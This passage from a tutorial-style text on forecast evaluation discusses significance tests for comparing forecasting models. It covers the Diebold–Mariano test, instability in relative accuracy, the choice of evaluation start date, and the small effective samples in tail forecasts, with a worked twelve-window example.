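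The journal published three replies: Ord (2007), *Comments on "Significance tests harm progress in forecasting"*, Goodwin (2007), *Should we be using significance tests in forecasting research?*, and a comment by Stekler, who had helped re-examine the M3 results. Armstrong answered in *Statistical Significance Tests are Unnecessary Even When Properly Done and Properly Interpreted* (2007). By Armstrong's account, all three agreed that researchers often misuse tests and that readers misunderstand even the correct ones. Two still rejected his main claim, that tests are unnecessary even when people use and interpret them properly.

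Armstrong's position also varied in strength. Decision Science News' *Should you test for statistical significance?* includes a statement that tests "should never be used", but the article also says they might help decision makers, as quality control charts do. Deciding whether to replace model A is closer to that use than to reporting a scientific finding.

When comparing two models, the choice between reporting an interval and reporting a test is mostly about presentation. Both use the same arithmetic, and the 90 per cent interval for the gain lies entirely above zero exactly when the one-tailed test rejects at the 5 per cent level. The interval is the better summary because it also shows the size of the gain. But a company with a single record of twelve windows can't wait for a meta-analysis and still needs a decision rule.

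### Choosing a forecast without a test

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that a significance test is the wrong rule for choosing which of two models to forecast with. In Kunst's view, a forecaster usually has no reason to favor the simpler model by making it the null hypothesis, since a more sophisticated model takes few extra resources to run and may even improve the institution's reputation. The forecaster has to use one model or the other, but a test that fails to reject the null leaves a "demilitarized zone" in which neither model ranks above the other.

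Kunst also considers the null hypothesis implausible. Every forecasting model is a rough approximation to a complicated economy, and two different approximations would have exactly the same expected loss only by coincidence.

In one of Kunst's simulations, the Diebold–Mariano test could not choose between two simple models about 90 per cent of the time, averaged over the range of series considered. Neither model fully described the series being forecast. This is weaker evidence against testing than it seems, because each test used only ten forecasts. With so few forecasts, the test also rejected equal accuracy too often in another comparison. It did so at least 20 per cent of the time at a nominal 5 per cent level, even when the simpler model was correct and the larger one merely had an unnecessary coefficient to estimate. Kunst says that the objection is to testing itself, not to low power,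 so it has to rest on the argument about decisions.

That argument is sound when switching is free and there is no other reason to prefer either model. The company should then use model B because its MAE is lower, even if the p-value were 0.30. But companies often have reasons to prefer the established model. Switching may require new software and training, and when a new model is picked from many candidates, part of its lead is probably due to luck. Kunst accepts that a bias towards simple models may sometimes improve the choice of forecast.

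Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, call a significance test added to a comparison of past errors a "simplicity booster". When the larger model has one extra coefficient, choosing by AIC amounts in large samples to a two-tailed test at almost the 16 per cent level. A 5 per cent test is therefore much stricter than the AIC, which is designed to give good forecasts. They conclude that adding the test makes little sense in large samples, and that its value in small ones has to be settled by simulation.

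An analyst can answer the objection and still use the test by setting a higher significance level in advance, such as 20 per cent, when wrongly switching models would do little harm.

### An advantage that fades

A single average also hides when the gain occurred. As the earlier split into halves showed, model B's lead comes from the first six windows. The one-tailed paired t-test gives very different results for different parts of the record:

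| Windows used | A's MAE minus B's | One-tailed p-value for "B is better" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 2.00 | 0.0006 |
| 1–12 | 1.00 | 0.048 |
| 3–12 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 7–12 | −0.17 | 0.58 |
| 9–12 | −1.00 | 0.85 |

An analyst who checked the results after every window and stopped at the eighth would have reported overwhelming evidence for B, while one who began with the third window would have found no significant result.

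The decline could be due to chance. A two-tailed t-test for a change in the average loss difference between the two halves gives a p-value of about 0.03, but anyone who has already seen the pattern can easily find a split that makes it look significant. The decline could also be real, for example because the process behind the data changed and model B's coefficients are now out of date.

The Diebold–Mariano test assumes that the expected loss difference stays the same throughout the record. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the test rejects too rarely when this difference changes. The usual estimate of the long-run variance measures deviations from the overall mean. If one model is better early and the other late, the loss differences stay on one side of that mean for a long time and then on the other.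 The estimate counts this lasting change as noise, which makes the standard error too large.

Their remedy is to measure each deviation from a local mean, which is a weighted average of the loss differences in nearby periods. The numerator of the statistic is still the overall average loss difference. The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate on average over the record, even if each was better at different times.

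In simulations with 75 forecasts, the expected difference moved smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5 and the random variation had a standard deviation of 1. The models were equally accurate on average, so a two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level should have rejected equal accuracy about 5 per cent of the time. The standard test rejected it 0.2 per cent of the time and the modified test 4.7 per cent. The modified test can reject too often when the mean is constant and the differences are strongly correlated, because it can treat correlation as a changing mean. In the worst such case with 75 forecasts, it rejected 8.8 per cent of the time, against 6.7 per cent for the standard test.

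Harvey and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of UK house price growth over 132 quarters, from 1991 to 2023. One model used changes in the ratio of rents to prices, and the benchmark used only past price growth. For absolute errors one quarter ahead, the p-value in favour of the benchmark was 0.211 with the standard test and 0.036 with the modified one. Both p-values are one-tailed in the direction of the observed difference, so a reader who had not chosen a direction beforehand would need to double the second to about 0.07. The difference in squared errors was not significant under either test.

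The benchmark's advantage in that comparison came mostly from the early years, and by the end of the record the rent-based model was more accurate. The modified test therefore gives stronger evidence about past accuracy, but it doesn't make the benchmark a better choice for forecasting the next quarter.

The same thing happens in the running example if the analyst uses a crude version of the method and measures each loss difference from the mean of its own half of the record. The standard error falls from 0.55 to 0.44, t rises from 1.82 to 2.25, and the p-value falls to about 0.02. This strengthens the evidence that B was better on average over these twelve windows, but only on the assumption that B's advantage has since disappeared, which would give the company little reason to switch.

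### Choosing where the evaluation starts

When two models' relative performance changes over time, an analyst can alter the result by moving the start of the evaluation. Richter and Smetanina (2020), in *Forecast Evaluation and Selection in Unstable Environments*, compare two models that forecast the daily variance of IBM's share returns and differ only in whether they assume normal or heavier-tailed errors. The evaluation always ends in 2017, but its starting date varies over a range of days from December 2010 onwards. For many starting dates, the models' squared errors do not differ significantly under the Diebold–Mariano test. For others, one model is significantly better, but which one depends on the date chosen.

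This example shows that the choice of date can even reverse which model wins. It does not prove that the models' relative accuracy changed, because trying many dates produces extra false rejections, as Hansen and Timmermann found, and the later dates leave few observations.

Richter and Smetanina ask separately which model was better in the past and which to use next. For the past, they average the expected loss differences over nearly the whole record, giving less weight to periods when the differences vary more. This removes the choice of starting date but changes the null hypothesis. If model B gains 1 unit per window in one half of the record and loses 1 unit per window in the other half, where the differences are twice as variable, the plain average is zero but the weighted average favours B. A company that pays £1 for every unit of error should use the plain average.

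They estimate the probability that each model will have the lower loss in the next period. This helps someone who must choose a model now, although the model that more often has the lower loss can still have the higher average error. The estimate also depends heavily on the last few periods.

A simpler safeguard is to name the whole evaluation period in the test plan and publish a graph of the running total of loss differences. In the example, the total climbs to 16 by window 8 and then falls to 12, so B gained nothing in the last four windows. If the company can wait, it should keep using both models and see whether the decline continues.

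### Large losses that are rare

Even a long record can contain little evidence if the comparison between models depends on a few bad days. Coelho (2026) shows this in *Comparing tail forecasts* for forecasts of extremes, such as the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 2.5 per cent of days. Suppose one model puts that loss at 3 per cent and another at 4. On days when the actual loss is below both forecasts, the lower forecast scores better by an amount the analyst could have calculated beforehand. Only days when the loss exceeds at least one forecast add evidence about which model is better.

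If the forecasts are accurate, a 250-day record contains about six such days, and Coelho argues that this number is the effective sample size. When the record contains hardly any, the less cautious model scores better almost every day by a predictable amount. The variance estimate is then small, and the Diebold–Mariano test can show that model as significantly better even if it is worse.

Coelho compared six models on seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4 per cent contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 per cent of those that favoured the more cautious model. The usual small-sample corrections do not solve the problem.

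Coelho's results do not apply directly to MAE and RMSE, for which no loss difference is known beforehand. But the t-test failed in a similar way in the earlier example, where the new model was usually slightly closer but occasionally much worse. A longer record can have the same problem if the large misses are rarer. If each day independently has a 1 in 250 chance of a large miss, 37 per cent of 250-day records will contain none.

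The analyst should therefore count both the forecast windows and the large errors. If there are only one or two large errors, it helps to run both models on an earlier period known to be difficult, such as a financial crisis or an unusually cold winter, and to report the errors from that period separately.
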